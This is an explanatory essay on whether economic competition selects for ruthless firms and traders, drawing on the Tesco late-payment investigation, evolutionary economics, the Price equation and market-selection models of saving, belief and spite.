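# Does economic competition favour the ruthless, and what would that mean for an economy of abundance or of AIs?

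## What does it mean to say that competition selects for ruthlessness?

Market competition is the contest among buyers and sellers for customers, workers and capital. Writers have disagreed for about three centuries about how it affects character, and in particular whether it rewards people who cheat and exploit others or people who keep their word. Since Darwin, they have often borrowed from biology and said that markets "select" some firms and traders over others, as an environment selects among organisms, and that the survivors' conduct eventually becomes the norm. The question now also applies to AI systems, because they have begun to do commercial work and are far easier to copy than people.

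Suppose two grocers, Ames and Birch, each buy £100 million of stock a year on the same written terms. Ames pays its suppliers on the agreed day, while Birch pays sixty days late. At any moment, Birch therefore holds about £16 million that it should already have paid out. If it would otherwise have to borrow that money at 6%, paying late saves it about £1 million a year. It uses the saving to cut prices, and some of Ames's customers switch to Birch.

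These facts alone don't show that Birch will take over the market. Suppliers who expect to wait may raise their prices by 1%, which would cost Birch £1 million and wipe out its gain. The best suppliers may refuse to deal with it, or a regulator may step in. Even if Birch stays ahead, it will take over only if it spends the money on growth rather than dividends, its new branches also pay late, and Ames does not respond. If Ames starts paying late too, cheating becomes standard practice even though Birch has not taken over the market.

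Conduct like Birch's is on record. In *Investigation into Tesco plc*, Tacon (2016) reported her findings as Groceries Code Adjudicator, the official who enforces a code on how large British supermarkets treat their direct suppliers. Tesco paid the vast majority of undisputed invoices on the agreed terms, but between June 2013 and February 2015 it also "knowingly delayed paying money to suppliers in order to improve its own financial position". It took up to 24 months to repay some of what it owed, and its buyers often used overdue money as leverage in the next negotiation. Tacon made no finding on whether anyone had committed a crime. Retail Week's *Tesco “acted unreasonably” by delaying payments to suppliers* carried an apology from Dave Lewis, who ran Tesco. He said that the fixation on operating margin had damaged the business as well as its relations with suppliers. If the company's own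 account is right, Tesco did not benefit from its cheating.

### Ruthless, selfish and nice

Ruthlessness is a readiness to harm, deceive or exploit others whenever it is advantageous. Selfishness is caring only about one's own gain. Niceness is a readiness to accept a loss, or forgo a gain, for the sake of others. Particular cases soon show that these traits are distinct, although in ordinary talk people treat the ruthless and the selfish as the same people and everyone else as nice.

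A selfish trader may be honest. Hirschman (1982), in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, quotes a commercial handbook by Samuel Ricard, first published in 1704, whose merchant avoids scandal "for fear of damaging his credit standing". If only that fear keeps him honest, he would presumably cheat whenever it was profitable, so he counts as ruthless by disposition. But if cheating is never profitable, his customers cannot tell him from someone who is honest on principle. Someone can also be ruthless without being selfish, like a hospital manager who withholds suppliers' money to keep a ward open. A shopkeeper who pays on time because her religion forbids debt is not ruthless, but she is not nice in this sense either, because she would pay just as promptly if she disliked her suppliers.

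Conduct also depends on whom a firm is dealing with. The sociologist Georg Simmel, whom Hirschman discusses at length, pointed out that sellers compete for the favour of a third person, the customer. Antagonism toward rivals makes sellers more attentive to what the customer wants, sometimes before the customer knows it. A firm can therefore be attentive to its buyers because it is merciless to its competitors.

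A trader's profit depends on what he does and how others respond, and only indirectly on his motives. So if honest dealing is profitable, competition can make it more common without increasing the number of unselfish traders.

### From a difference between firms to selection

Selection is change in a population that happens because some members survive, grow or get copied more than others. Lewontin (1970) gave three conditions for it in *The Units of Selection*. Members of the population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and the advantage must pass from parent to offspring, so that the offspring of successful members tend to be successful too. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited formulation, and then offers two new ones. Lewontin's conditions don't require genes. A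 correlation between parent and offspring is enough, and culture can produce one.

There is certainly variation among British grocers. Fruitnet's *Waitrose is again deemed to be the most compliant retailer* (2026) reports that suppliers' ratings of how well 14 large retailers keep to the code ranged from 69% to 98%. These are perceptions, but the gap is wide for firms that sell much the same goods under the same rules.

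Heredity is harder to find, because firms don't have offspring in the ordinary sense. Instead, a firm's way of doing things has to persist, through its manuals, training and bonus schemes. At Tesco a plausible carrier was the margin target, which Tacon found to be a major focus of the commercial team. If each branch of Birch instead tossed a coin every January to decide whether to pay on time, late-paying branches might grow faster all year, but this would not make the following year's conduct any worse. Tesco's habits were less durable than genes. By the time Tacon published, the overwhelming majority of the suppliers she spoke to said relations had improved since the period under investigation.

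Propagation comes in degrees. In biology, fitness is the rate at which an organism reproduces, and the word extends to the rate at which a firm or a practice survives, grows or gets copied. If late payment really does give Birch an edge, so that it grows 5% a year while Ames grows 3%, the ratio of Birch's sales to Ames's rises each year by a factor of 1.05/1.03, or about 1.019. If they start with equal sales, Birch needs about 114 years to reach nine tenths of the trade. Selection can be much faster in biology. In Lewontin's example of evening primroses, one type of pollen has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over another, and if nothing opposes it, the gene behind the weaker type becomes ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. A small edge between large firms works so slowly that something else, such as a new purchasing manual, will usually change conduct first.

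Selection does not need scarcity either, so abundance alone does not stop it. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. The strain that divides faster becomes the larger share of the population, although neither takes anything from the other.

Whether selection favours ruthlessness also depends on whether the population consists of employees or firms. Lewontin describes a mould in which a variant particle crowds out the normal one inside the cell, but an organism left with only the variant dies. Selection among particles therefore favours the variant, while selection among organisms works against it. Something similar could happen in a company. A buyer who squeezes suppliers hits his targets and is promoted, and his colleagues copy him, but the company loses its best suppliers. Ruthlessness would then spread within the company while the company shrank.

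Real markets may or may not work this way. The economist Armen Alchian made a well-known case in 1950 for seeing firms in these terms, but Lewontin's review gives reason for caution. He found plenty of theory about natural selection on units other than the individual organism, but almost no direct evidence of it.

### Three ways for conduct to change

When the two grocers have equal shares of the trade, with Ames paying suppliers on the day and Birch paying sixty days late, the average pound reaches suppliers 30 days late. Some years later, the average has risen to 36 days. This could be because Birch's share has grown from 50% to 60% while neither firm has changed its habits, or because the shares have stayed the same and Ames has begun to pay 12 days late. The average delay is the same in both cases, but selection has occurred only in the first.

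The second history could have happened in two ways. Ames may have seen Birch prosper and copied it, which is imitation. Or Ames's bank may have raised the price of its overdraft, making late payment worthwhile whatever Birch was doing. This is an incentive effect, in which the same agent behaves differently because its rewards have changed.

Each of these produces a different pattern. Under selection, each firm's conduct stays roughly constant while market shares shift, and the firms that close are disproportionately the prompt payers. Under imitation, prompt payers start paying late after they see a late payer do well, and the first to switch are those best placed to see it, such as a rival that has hired Birch's buyers. Under an incentive effect, firms switch at about the same time when the terms change, including firms that had nobody to copy, and they tend to switch back when the terms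 do.

Evidence that separates selection from changes within firms is rare, and the clearest example concerns efficiency rather than ethics. Backus (2020), in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, studied American plants that make ready-mix concrete. Wet concrete does not travel well, so there are hundreds of separate local markets. Plants in crowded markets get more output from the same inputs, either because competition drives weak plants out or because it makes each plant better. Only surviving plants appear in the data, so Backus modelled the decision to close and used the model to correct for this. He estimated that doubling the number of plants in a market raises output from the same inputs by 4.56% through changes within plants and by 0.46% through selection, though he could not statistically distinguish the selection figure from zero.

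He then checked the result in a way that relied less on the model. If competition works by removing the worst plants, the bottom of the productivity range should rise and the top should stay where it is. He found no sign that selection of this kind was producing the pattern. This is striking because about a third of the plants in his data disappeared between one five-yearly census and the next, so selection had many chances to operate. Less productive plants do close more often, but on his evidence low productivity raises the chance of closing no more in crowded markets than in quiet ones. His within-plant effect would include anything that plants learned by copying their neighbours, so the method separates selection from other causes but does not separate those causes from each other.

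No such study exists for the supermarkets, but the available evidence fits a change in incentives better than a change in which firms survive. Tesco stayed in business and changed its conduct after exposure and investigation. Since April 2015 the adjudicator has also been able to fine a retailer up to 1% of its annual British turnover. The UK Government's *Statutory Review of the Groceries Code Adjudicator* found that suppliers' problems kept falling after the first survey in 2014. The Groceries Code Adjudicator's *High Code compliance maintained as some supplier issues increase* (2026) recorded a small rise, from 30% to 32%, in the share of suppliers who had experienced a problem in the past year. This trend cannot show that the threat of fines caused the earlier improvement.

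The statement that competition breeds ruthlessness may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that ruthless agents do better. This is a claim about fitness, and it could be true in a market where nobody's conduct ever changed. The second is that competitive pressure makes the same agents behave worse, which could be true even if the worst of them all went bankrupt. The third is that competition changes what future agents value. This requires much more, because values must pass from one generation of agents to the next and must make a difference to conduct that affects success. If honesty is so reliably profitable that selfish and nice traders behave alike, selection cannot favour either type.

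### Winning customers and taking from them

Birch could beat Ames by running a better warehouse, by withholding money it owes its suppliers, or by setting fire to Ames's lorries. Ames loses customers in every case, and its owner may be equally miserable, but it would be odd to call running a better warehouse ruthless. A firm that competes by service needs customers to choose it, knowing roughly what they are agreeing to. Force and fraud impose losses on people who had no choice or did not know what they were agreeing to.

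Much commercial conduct lies in between. Tesco's suppliers had signed contracts with it voluntarily, but they had not agreed to pay the same invoice twice, as some in effect did when Tesco issued duplicates and deducted both amounts. When a buyer ties repayment of an old debt it owes a supplier to the terms of a new promotion, the supplier agrees, but not freely.

Whether ruthlessness is an advantage depends largely on which methods competitors can use, and markets alone do not determine that. Hirschman reports that the sociologist Talcott Parsons thought the rules against fraud in the marketplace came from a sense of common obligation that every society must have, and not at all from the market. Hirschman also recalls that the commercial expansion of early modern Europe was often violent, and that the violence was mainly inflicted on Africa, Asia and America. Commerce could therefore look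 gentle to Europeans at home, since most of those it harmed worst lived elsewhere.

### Does commerce soften manners or use up morals?

Eighteenth-century writers mostly thought that commerce improved people. Hirschman calls this view *doux commerce*, or gentle commerce, after Montesquieu, who wrote that wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle. William Robertson and Condorcet repeated the point, and Thomas Paine thought that commerce was bringing nations and individuals together by making them useful to one another. Few of them explained how commerce would do this. Ricard's handbook has the most detailed account Hirschman could find. In it, a proud man who goes into trade becomes accommodating and helpful, learns to deliberate, and becomes honest, or at least careful to look honest, because he needs credit and a good reputation. Hume and Adam Smith thought commerce made people hardworking,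 frugal, punctual and honest.

The opposite view became prominent in the nineteenth century, after the Industrial Revolution had brought to Europe some of the upheaval that trade had earlier caused abroad. Hirschman calls it the self-destruction thesis, which holds that markets wear away the morals they rely on. The economist Fred Hirsch gave its fullest modern statement in 1976. He argued that contracts depend on truthfulness, trust and restraint, which people had learned largely from religion and older communities. In his view, a society that encourages everyone to pursue their own advantage weakens religion and community without replacing the morals they taught. Such a society also needs public-spirited officials to manage the economy, but has no way to produce them.

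In Hirschman's telling, both sides argue that markets change people, not that markets select among them. Ricard's proud man becomes humbler himself, rather than going bankrupt and being replaced by a humbler man. Hirsch likewise describes old habits weakening in the same citizens or their children. Evidence on which firms survive would therefore not settle the dispute.

Hirschman observed that economists who admired markets could have defended them as a source of trust, but their ideal of perfect competition conflicted with this defence. Under perfect competition, traders are numerous, anonymous and fully informed, so they have no reason to get to know each other. The softening effect requires people who bargain, remember each other and meet again, as they do in markets that fall short of the ideal. If so, adding competitors could weaken the ties that kept Ricard's merchant honest, unless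 his reputation travelled with him.

Hirschman thought both views were very probably right at once. In his view, regular trading builds trust and some feeling for others, but it also spreads calculation into every part of life, so the moral basis of a market society is constantly being depleted and renewed. He compared this to a firm with both income and outgoings. The comparison is sensible, but it gives no figures for either effect. He wrote that anyone who predicts that the losses will exceed the gains would have to say under what special circumstances, and he left it to others to find them. *Moral Views of Market Society*, a later review by Fourcade and Healy, found the rival views still in circulation, both as theories and as moral arguments.

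## How far is market competition like Darwinian evolution?

Economists in 1950 generally assumed that a firm chooses whatever course brings it the most profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that no firm could follow this rule, because every course has a range of possible results, the ranges overlap, and nobody knows beforehand which result will occur. He thought economists could still keep most of their predictions, because profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever their owners intended.

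He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will soon be. He applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and no employer changes his workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive, and the average firm then uses less labour.

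Competition can favour ruthless behaviour even when there is no bad motive behind it. Birch, the grocer that pays its suppliers sixty days late, may do so because its accounts department is badly run. If late payment is profitable and Birch reinvests the money, it will still grow, and someone who studies the trade twenty years later may mistake the late payments for a deliberate strategy.

In Alchian's account, a firm survives if it makes a positive profit, which is easier than making the largest possible profit. He compared competition to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." If Ames forgoes £1 million a year by paying on time and still makes a £2 million profit, it stays in business. But that profit may shrink if its rivals use their gains from paying late to cut prices.

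He also warned against inferring merit from survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. We can therefore learn little about a firm's methods, honest or crooked, from its having lasted a century unless we know how many firms started out with it.

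Alchian thought that real firms, rather than acting at random, copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. On this view, selection can act on practices as well as on firms. If Ames gives up prompt payment and copies Birch's late payment, there is selection among practices but not among firms, because late payment has gained a user and prompt payment has lost one.

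### Planning, maximising and routines

Milton Friedman took the idea further in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, where he defended the assumption that firms maximise profit against the complaint that managers don't actually do this. He replied that managers may act from habit or by chance, but a business will prosper and expand if it happens to act as a profit maximiser would. Otherwise it will tend to lose resources and need outside money to survive. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit. If he was right, surviving firms would cheat whenever cheating was profitable, and decent firms would last only where decency paid.

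Alchian's argument does not go that far. Selection can only pick from what firms have tried, and he thought it might be rash for an economist to assume that the result will approach the best possible action. He compared trial and error to a short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may never reach the top of the heap, because it would first have to go down. Levallois (2009), in *One analogy can hide another*, observed that both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation have nevertheless claimed Alchian's article as their own.

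Edith Penrose objected to the comparison with biology in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952) because it explained what firms do while leaving out the people who decide it. Animals compete because they produce more young than can survive, whereas people start firms because they hope to make money. A theory without motives therefore cannot explain why firms compete at all. Firms also plan, and they can change the conditions that are supposed to select them. For example, a large grocer can lobby against a code on late payment.

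Sidney Winter found a different gap, the lack of heredity. A firm's growth spreads a lucky decision only if the firm keeps deciding the same way. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Winter filled this gap with routines, the settled procedures by which a firm sets prices, orders stock and pays its bills. Routines play the role of genes in their theory. A firm keeps its routines while profits are acceptable and takes them along when it expands. When profits fall, it searches for better ones, sometimes by copying a rival. Nelson and Winter called their theory Lamarckian, after the early evolutionary theorist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, because firms pass on what they have learned and tend to try new things when they are in trouble.

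A routine need not reflect the values of the people who carry it out. A clerk who would never cheat a neighbour may follow a schedule that pays suppliers after sixty days, and the schedule may outlast the manager who introduced it. Selection among routines could therefore make an industry more ruthless without much changing the people in it.

### The Price equation

How far a trait spreads depends on how much it helps firms grow and on how reliably firms keep it. In 1970 George Price, an American working on evolutionary theory in London, published an equation that separates these two things. In words, the change in the average level of a trait has two parts. One is the covariance between the trait and growth, which measures how far firms with more of the trait grow faster than others. The other is the average change in the trait within each firm, with firms that grow faster counting for more.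 In symbols:

ΔZ = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × Δz)/W

Here z is a firm's level of the trait, Δz is the change in that level over the period, and w is the factor by which the firm grows. Z and W are the averages of z and w across all firms, ΔZ is the change in Z, and E means "the average of".

Suppose that all firms start at the same size and half of them are ruthless. Ruthless firms have z = 1 and the others have z = 0. The ruthless firms grow 10% in a year (w = 1.1) and the others do not grow (w = 1). Average growth W is then 1.05 and the covariance is 0.025. If no firm changes its behaviour, the second part is zero, and the ruthless share rises by 0.025/1.05, or 2.4 percentage points, from 50% to 52.4%. Ordinary arithmetic gives the same answer, since 50 units of ruthless business have become 55, out of a total of 105.

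Now suppose that 5% of the ruthless firms reform at the end of the year, perhaps because new managers arrive or customers complain. The second part of the equation becomes −0.0275/1.05, or −2.6 percentage points. The ruthless share ends the year at 49.8%, lower than it began, even though ruthless firms grew faster than the others all year.

If growth and the rate of reform stay the same every year, and no decent firm turns ruthless, the ruthless share settles at 45%, where growth adds as much as reform takes away. With no reform, it would reach 90% in about 23 years. If more than about 9% of ruthless firms reformed each year, ruthlessness would eventually die out despite its large advantage in growth.

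Changes within firms can also raise the ruthless share without any selection among firms. If every firm grows at the same rate but 5% of the decent ones turn ruthless during the year, the ruthless share rises from 50% to 52.5%. Imitation and incentive effects both belong in the second part of the equation.

### Firms and organisms compared

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) used a simpler form of the equation to argue that corporations do not evolve in any strong sense. He was answering the claim that selection pressure arises whenever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. He accepted that incompetent corporations go bust, but asked how much selection could accumulate over time.

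His main objection was that corporations do not copy themselves accurately. DNA passes from one generation to the next with about one error per hundred million letters. A corporation owes much of its character to a few senior people, and it cannot copy them when it spins off a new company. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, then selection from more than four generations back no longer has any effect. He compared corporations to stars. We see fewer of the stars that burn out quickly, but this does not make the next stars burn longer, because stars do not inherit their lifespans.

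Corporations have also had few generations. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and he thought corporations would have had at most ten so far, even if they copied themselves perfectly. But counting generations may understate what selection can do among firms, because a firm can grow without having offspring. A chain that opens 500 branches has copied its purchasing manual 500 times, and the copies may be very accurate if head office insists on the manual.

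Chance has more influence when there are fewer competitors. A new gene with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of eventually taking over a population, because bad luck usually eliminates it while it is still rare. In bacteria, the same useful mutation can occur many times, so it gets many chances to spread. But a national grocery trade may have only a dozen or so large firms, and one failed merger could easily outweigh years of small differences in how they treat their suppliers.

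Foresight is probably the largest difference. Mutations are random, but managers design a bonus scheme for a purpose and can drop it before it ruins them. Yudkowsky concluded that the complicated features of corporations come almost entirely from human intelligence, while bankruptcy adds a little by removing some designs. Foresight can either spread ruthlessness or curb it, because managers can copy a profitable abuse within months but can also abandon it once an investigation begins, as Tesco did.

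His argument is persuasive about complicated things, such as an eye or a supermarket's supply chain, which take many rounds of selection to build. Ruthlessness needs much less selection, because everybody already knows how to do things like pay a bill late, and selection only has to make them more common. A reader's comment under the essay illustrated the general point with an imagined population of tiny self-copying machines, each with a circuit that stops it from copying itself for ever. If one machine lost that circuit, its descendants could multiply without limit after a single step of selection, without any new complex design.

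Another commenter pointed out that corporations can copy a successful idea without reproducing. A third replied that such copying is slower than it sounds, since few American companies had adopted statistical quality control even after its advocates had promoted it for half a century. These are comments in a discussion, not research, but they suggest that researchers would have to measure how quickly a profitable practice spreads between firms and how much of it is lost in copying.

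Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen argue for the comparison in *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010). Their "generalized Darwinism" holds that the same broad principles of variation, inheritance and selection apply to any population of the right kind, much as Lewontin's conditions do, though the details differ greatly between cells and companies. In their account, habits and routines are copied, and the firms that carry them compete. The theory also covers plans, which it treats as one source of variation, and the habits of thought that produce plans have a history that needs explaining too. Hodgson and Knudsen also distinguish selection that merely removes some members of a population from selection in which the survivors leave successors that resemble them. Yudkowsky's stars undergo only the first kind, while a growing chain of shops might undergo both.

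This answers Penrose better than Yudkowsky, because firms that plan can still be subject to selection, but the selection may be too weak to matter. An economist using generalized Darwinism looks for what varies among firms, what they retain and what helps them grow. The theory cannot predict whether late payers will displace prompt ones, because that depends on the size of the two parts of Price's equation in a particular trade.

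### How strong is selection among real firms?

Economists have mostly measured selection on efficiency, since there is far more data on output than on how firms treat people. The usual measure of efficiency can mislead, because when economists don't know how many goods a plant makes, they divide its revenue by its inputs, so a plant that charges high prices looks efficient. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Plants that made more goods from the same inputs tended to charge lower prices, while plants that earned more revenue from the same inputs tended to charge higher prices. Efficiency and demand each affected which plants survived, and earlier studies had understated both effects by mixing them together.

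A plant can therefore survive by producing cheaply or by charging more, but either way it needs profit. Ruthless behaviour can also provide that profit. An extra £1 million that a grocer gains by withholding money it owes suppliers would help it survive as much as £1 million from a better warehouse, as long as nobody retaliates.

An industry's productivity can rise because its firms improve, or because the more productive firms take a larger share of the business. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, separated these effects for 36,144 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees in France, Britain, Germany and the United States, mostly between 2000 and 2007. The American firms were all listed companies. In the median industry, shifts in employment between firms accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United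 States, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany, where jobs had moved slightly towards less productive firms. Nearly all the rest came from changes within firms.

Industries differ widely around these medians. In textiles, shifts between firms accounted for 57% of productivity growth in France but reduced it in the other three countries. In computers and electronics, the share was 51% in Britain, about 30% in both France and the United States, and −3% in Germany. Dosi and colleagues found no sign that selection was consistently stronger in Britain and the United States, which have a reputation for freer markets.

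Since firms compete for customers rather than employees, they also tested whether productivity predicted sales growth. In the median industry, productivity accounted for between 14% and 19% of the variation in growth, depending on the country. Almost all of this came from year-to-year changes in a firm's productivity, and almost none from its general level. This is a problem for the evolutionary view, because selection requires firms with a lasting advantage to keep growing faster than others. Selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms, but still weak. The authors expected any bias in their estimates to exaggerate the link between productivity and growth.

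*Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Secchi and colleagues, 2010), an earlier study of Italian and French firms, helps to explain the weakness. It found that more efficient firms had persistently higher profits, but that neither efficiency nor profit had much to do with growth. According to Dosi and colleagues, productivity explained only about 3% to 5% of the variation in growth in that study. Friedman's argument depends on profitable firms expanding, and many of these firms apparently did not. Their owners may have taken the money out or been content with the size of their firms.

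Selection through firm closures could still be strong. Dosi and colleagues could not tell a firm that had closed from one whose records were missing, so their figures mainly describe firms that stayed in business. Other research they cite found that about half of new firms die within five years. Estimates of how much this turnover adds to productivity are small in American and Israeli data but considerable in Canadian data. In more recent work on concrete, Backus did model closures, and he found no sign that competition made closures more selective.

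The gaps in efficiency that survive all this are very large. In the average British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the mean was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it. If markets move business so slowly between firms that far apart, they will probably not move it quickly towards a grocer that saves 1% of its purchasing bill by paying late. But the comparison is indirect. A ruthless owner may care more about expansion than an efficient one does, and data on surviving firms would largely miss any gains a firm made by driving its rivals out of business.

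## Which traits survive in economic models of selection?

Data on factories and companies cover a few decades at most, so they cannot show what competition would favour over centuries. Economists have studied that question with mathematical models in which they fix how each agent behaves and calculate who ends up with the wealth. None of these models has a variable for ruthlessness. Models of investors have variables for how much people save and how well they predict events, and models of rival firms have one for how much each firm produces. We can therefore use the models to compare ruthless and nice agents only by how they differ in saving, prediction or output.

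### Saving and accurate beliefs

Lawrence Blume and David Easley began asking in 1981 whether markets move resources towards people who make good decisions. The traders in their models live for ever and compete only for wealth, so a trader "vanishes" when his consumption shrinks towards zero. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) works through a simple case in which traders bet each season on which of two events will happen.

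Suppose each season has a 60% chance of being wet and is otherwise dry. Cole knows this, while Dunn thinks the chance is 50%. Each has £100 to invest and divides it according to his beliefs, so Cole puts £60 on wet and £40 on dry, and Dunn puts £50 on each. They then share the whole £200 in proportion to what each put on the outcome that occurred. After a wet season Cole has £109 and Dunn has £91. After a dry one Cole has £89 and Dunn has £111. Dunn does better in dry seasons, but there are fewer of them. If both keep reinvesting everything in the same proportions, then after 100 seasons, 60 of them wet, Cole is about seven and a half times as rich as Dunn.

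This assumes that both men reinvest the same fraction of their wealth. If Cole reinvests 95% each season and spends the rest, while Dunn reinvests 98%, then after the same 100 seasons Dunn is about three times as rich as Cole, although his beliefs are still wrong. Blume and Easley combine the two traits in a survival index:

s = log β − I

β is the trader's discount factor, which measures how much he values spending next season compared with spending now. In this example it is also the fraction he reinvests. I measures how far his beliefs are from the true probabilities, and is zero if they are exactly right. Cole's index is −0.051 and Dunn's is −0.040. The trader with the highest index eventually owns everything, and market prices come to reflect his beliefs. If that trader is Dunn, prices will permanently reflect his mistaken beliefs about the weather.

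Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a general version. It applies when markets are complete, so that people can bet on every event that matters to them, and when the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. Survival then depends only on discount factors and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk. If everyone is equally patient and at least one trader has correct beliefs, everyone whose beliefs stay wrong vanishes. In some cases, this process closely resembles biological selection. Thomas Norman has shown that when traders have the same kind of preferences as Cole and Dunn, their shares of consumption follow the replicator equation, the standard formula in evolutionary game theory for how a type spreads when it does better than average.

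In an earlier model, from 1992, Blume and Easley assumed only that each trader follows a rule for how much to save and how to bet, whether or not the rule serves any goal. They found that if one trader's rule gives his share of wealth the highest expected logarithmic growth rate, he eventually owns everything. A trader has such a rule if he saves at least as large a fraction of his wealth as anyone else and bets according to the true probabilities. Many rational people would not do this because they would rather spend more or take less risk, and traders whose rules fit no consistent goal can drive them out.

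In these models, what traders want money for doesn't affect their survival, because anything they take out of the market counts as consumption. A trader who spends 5% of his wealth a year on champagne falls behind exactly as fast as one who spends 5% on a children's hospital. If their forecasts are equally good, a selfish trader who spends a larger share of his wealth will lose to a philanthropist who spends a smaller one.

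### Patience and giving

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, studied patience alone, in an economy without bets or mistaken beliefs. His households work, save and own capital, but cannot borrow against future wages. Suppose one household will postpone spending for a return of 3% a year, while the others need 5% to do so. When capital is scarce and returns are high, everyone saves. As capital accumulates, the return falls. Once it is below 5%, the others start to spend their savings, while the patient household keeps buying capital until the return reaches 3%. By then it owns all the capital and the others live on their wages. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, had conjectured this in 1928. Later work, some of it by Becker, found that such an economy does not always settle into this state.

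Nobody behaves badly in Becker's model. The numbers of patient and impatient households stay the same, but ownership changes completely. Whether this change matters depends on what ownership brings, such as political influence or the power to decide what gets built.

Generosity can have the same effect as impatience. Suppose two investors start with £1 million each and earn 5% a year. One keeps the whole return, and the other gives away a fifth of it, so her fortune grows at 4%. After 100 years the first has about £131 million and the second about £50 million, a ratio of 2.6. After 1,000 years the ratio would be about 14,000. No real fortune could grow at these rates for so long, but the ratio depends only on the gap between the two rates.

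The giver donates about £12 million over the first century and still ends it 50 times richer than she began. But her share of all wealth falls from a half to about 28% after 100 years, and to less than 0.01% after 1,000. Her share would fall just as fast if she spent the money on luxuries, and it would not fall at all if she saved the whole return and gave later. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has based an argument about the long-run prospects of altruists on this option of giving later.

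In an economy that grows without limit, it also matters how quickly a trader's desire for more money fades as he gets richer. Everyone in such an economy expects to be richer later. A trader who will barely value extra money then prefers to spend more now, while one who will value it almost as much as he does today prefers to wait. Blume and Easley show that if growth is fast enough, the second trader can end up with almost everything, even if he is less patient or a worse forecaster. Both a miser and someone who wants to cure every case of malaria could have this trait.

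Firms face a similar problem, because an owner who takes out too much money can ruin a profitable business. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a result that Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner published in 1999. In Dutta and Radner's model, firms earn uncertain profits, and each decides how much to pay its owners and how much to keep in reserve. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest. Eventually a run of losses exhausts the reserve and bankrupts the firm. Firms that keep more in reserve have some chance of surviving for ever. After long enough, practically all the survivors may therefore be firms that did not do the best they could for their owners, which is a problem for Milton Friedman's defence of profit maximisation.

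### How mistaken and reckless traders can win

Real markets are not complete, and an accurate forecaster can lose if nobody offers the bet he wants to make. Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset that doubles an investor's money each period. A realist knows this, but an optimist believes that it triples. The realist saves a quarter of her wealth each period, while the optimist, who thinks saving is more rewarding than it is, saves three eighths. Both get the same return, so the optimist's wealth grows by half relative to the realist's every period. If they start equal, the realist has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods, even though she saves the right amount given what she wants. If she could bet against the optimist's forecast, she could win money from him each time he was wrong.

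Tarek Coury and Emanuela Sciubba showed that this problem is general. When markets are incomplete, a range of beliefs survives however patient the traders are, and some never approach the truth. Complete markets do select for accuracy, but they do it by ruining people who are wrong. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes circumstances in which that harm would justify limits on borrowing or trading.

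De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, argued that recklessness can win as well. Noise traders trade on mistaken beliefs. In this model they underestimate risk, so they take more of it than a sensible investor would and earn higher returns on average. De Long and colleagues concluded that if such traders do not affect prices, they will very probably end up with a large share of all wealth, even though they also spend more. Most of them fall behind, but a few are lucky enough to raise the group's share.

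Blume and Easley raise two objections. First, a group that owned most of the market would affect prices, and better-informed traders could then profit from its mistakes. Second, the lucky few can keep the group ahead only if the supply of traders is infinite, because in a fixed set of traders no one stays lucky forever.

The second objection also applies to cheating, if cheating is a gamble. Suppose 1,000 honest traders earn a safe 5% a year. Another 1,000 cheat and earn 12%, but each year the police catch 5% of the remaining cheats, who lose everything. After 50 years about 77 cheats are left, but together they own almost twice as much as all the honest traders. After 200 years there is about a 3% chance that any cheat is still trading. Blume and Easley are right about the very long run, but in this example De Long and colleagues' reasoning would hold for longer than most companies last.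 The example also leaves out the new cheats who keep entering real markets.

### Harming a rival at one's own expense

If survival depends on relative performance, as in Alchian's race, a firm can improve its chances by helping itself or by hurting its rivals. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that hurting rivals can work better when firms have market power, meaning that each is large enough to affect the price. A firm may give up some profit, and so reduce its own chances of survival, but still be more likely to survive than its profit-maximising rivals because it hurts them more. Schaffer calls such behaviour "spiteful", although the firm need not feel any spite.

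Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they make. If each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output. If one firm raises its output to 6, the price falls to 2. That firm then earns 12, which is 4 less than before, and its rival earns 8, which is 8 less. A merely ruthless firm would have stayed at 4 units because its own profit was higher there.

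If selection depends on relative profit, the rival has to respond, and the process ends when both firms make 6 units and the price is zero. Either firm could earn more by cutting back, but its rival would gain even more. If one firm drops to 5 units, for example, the price rises to 1, and that firm earns 5 while its rival earns 6.

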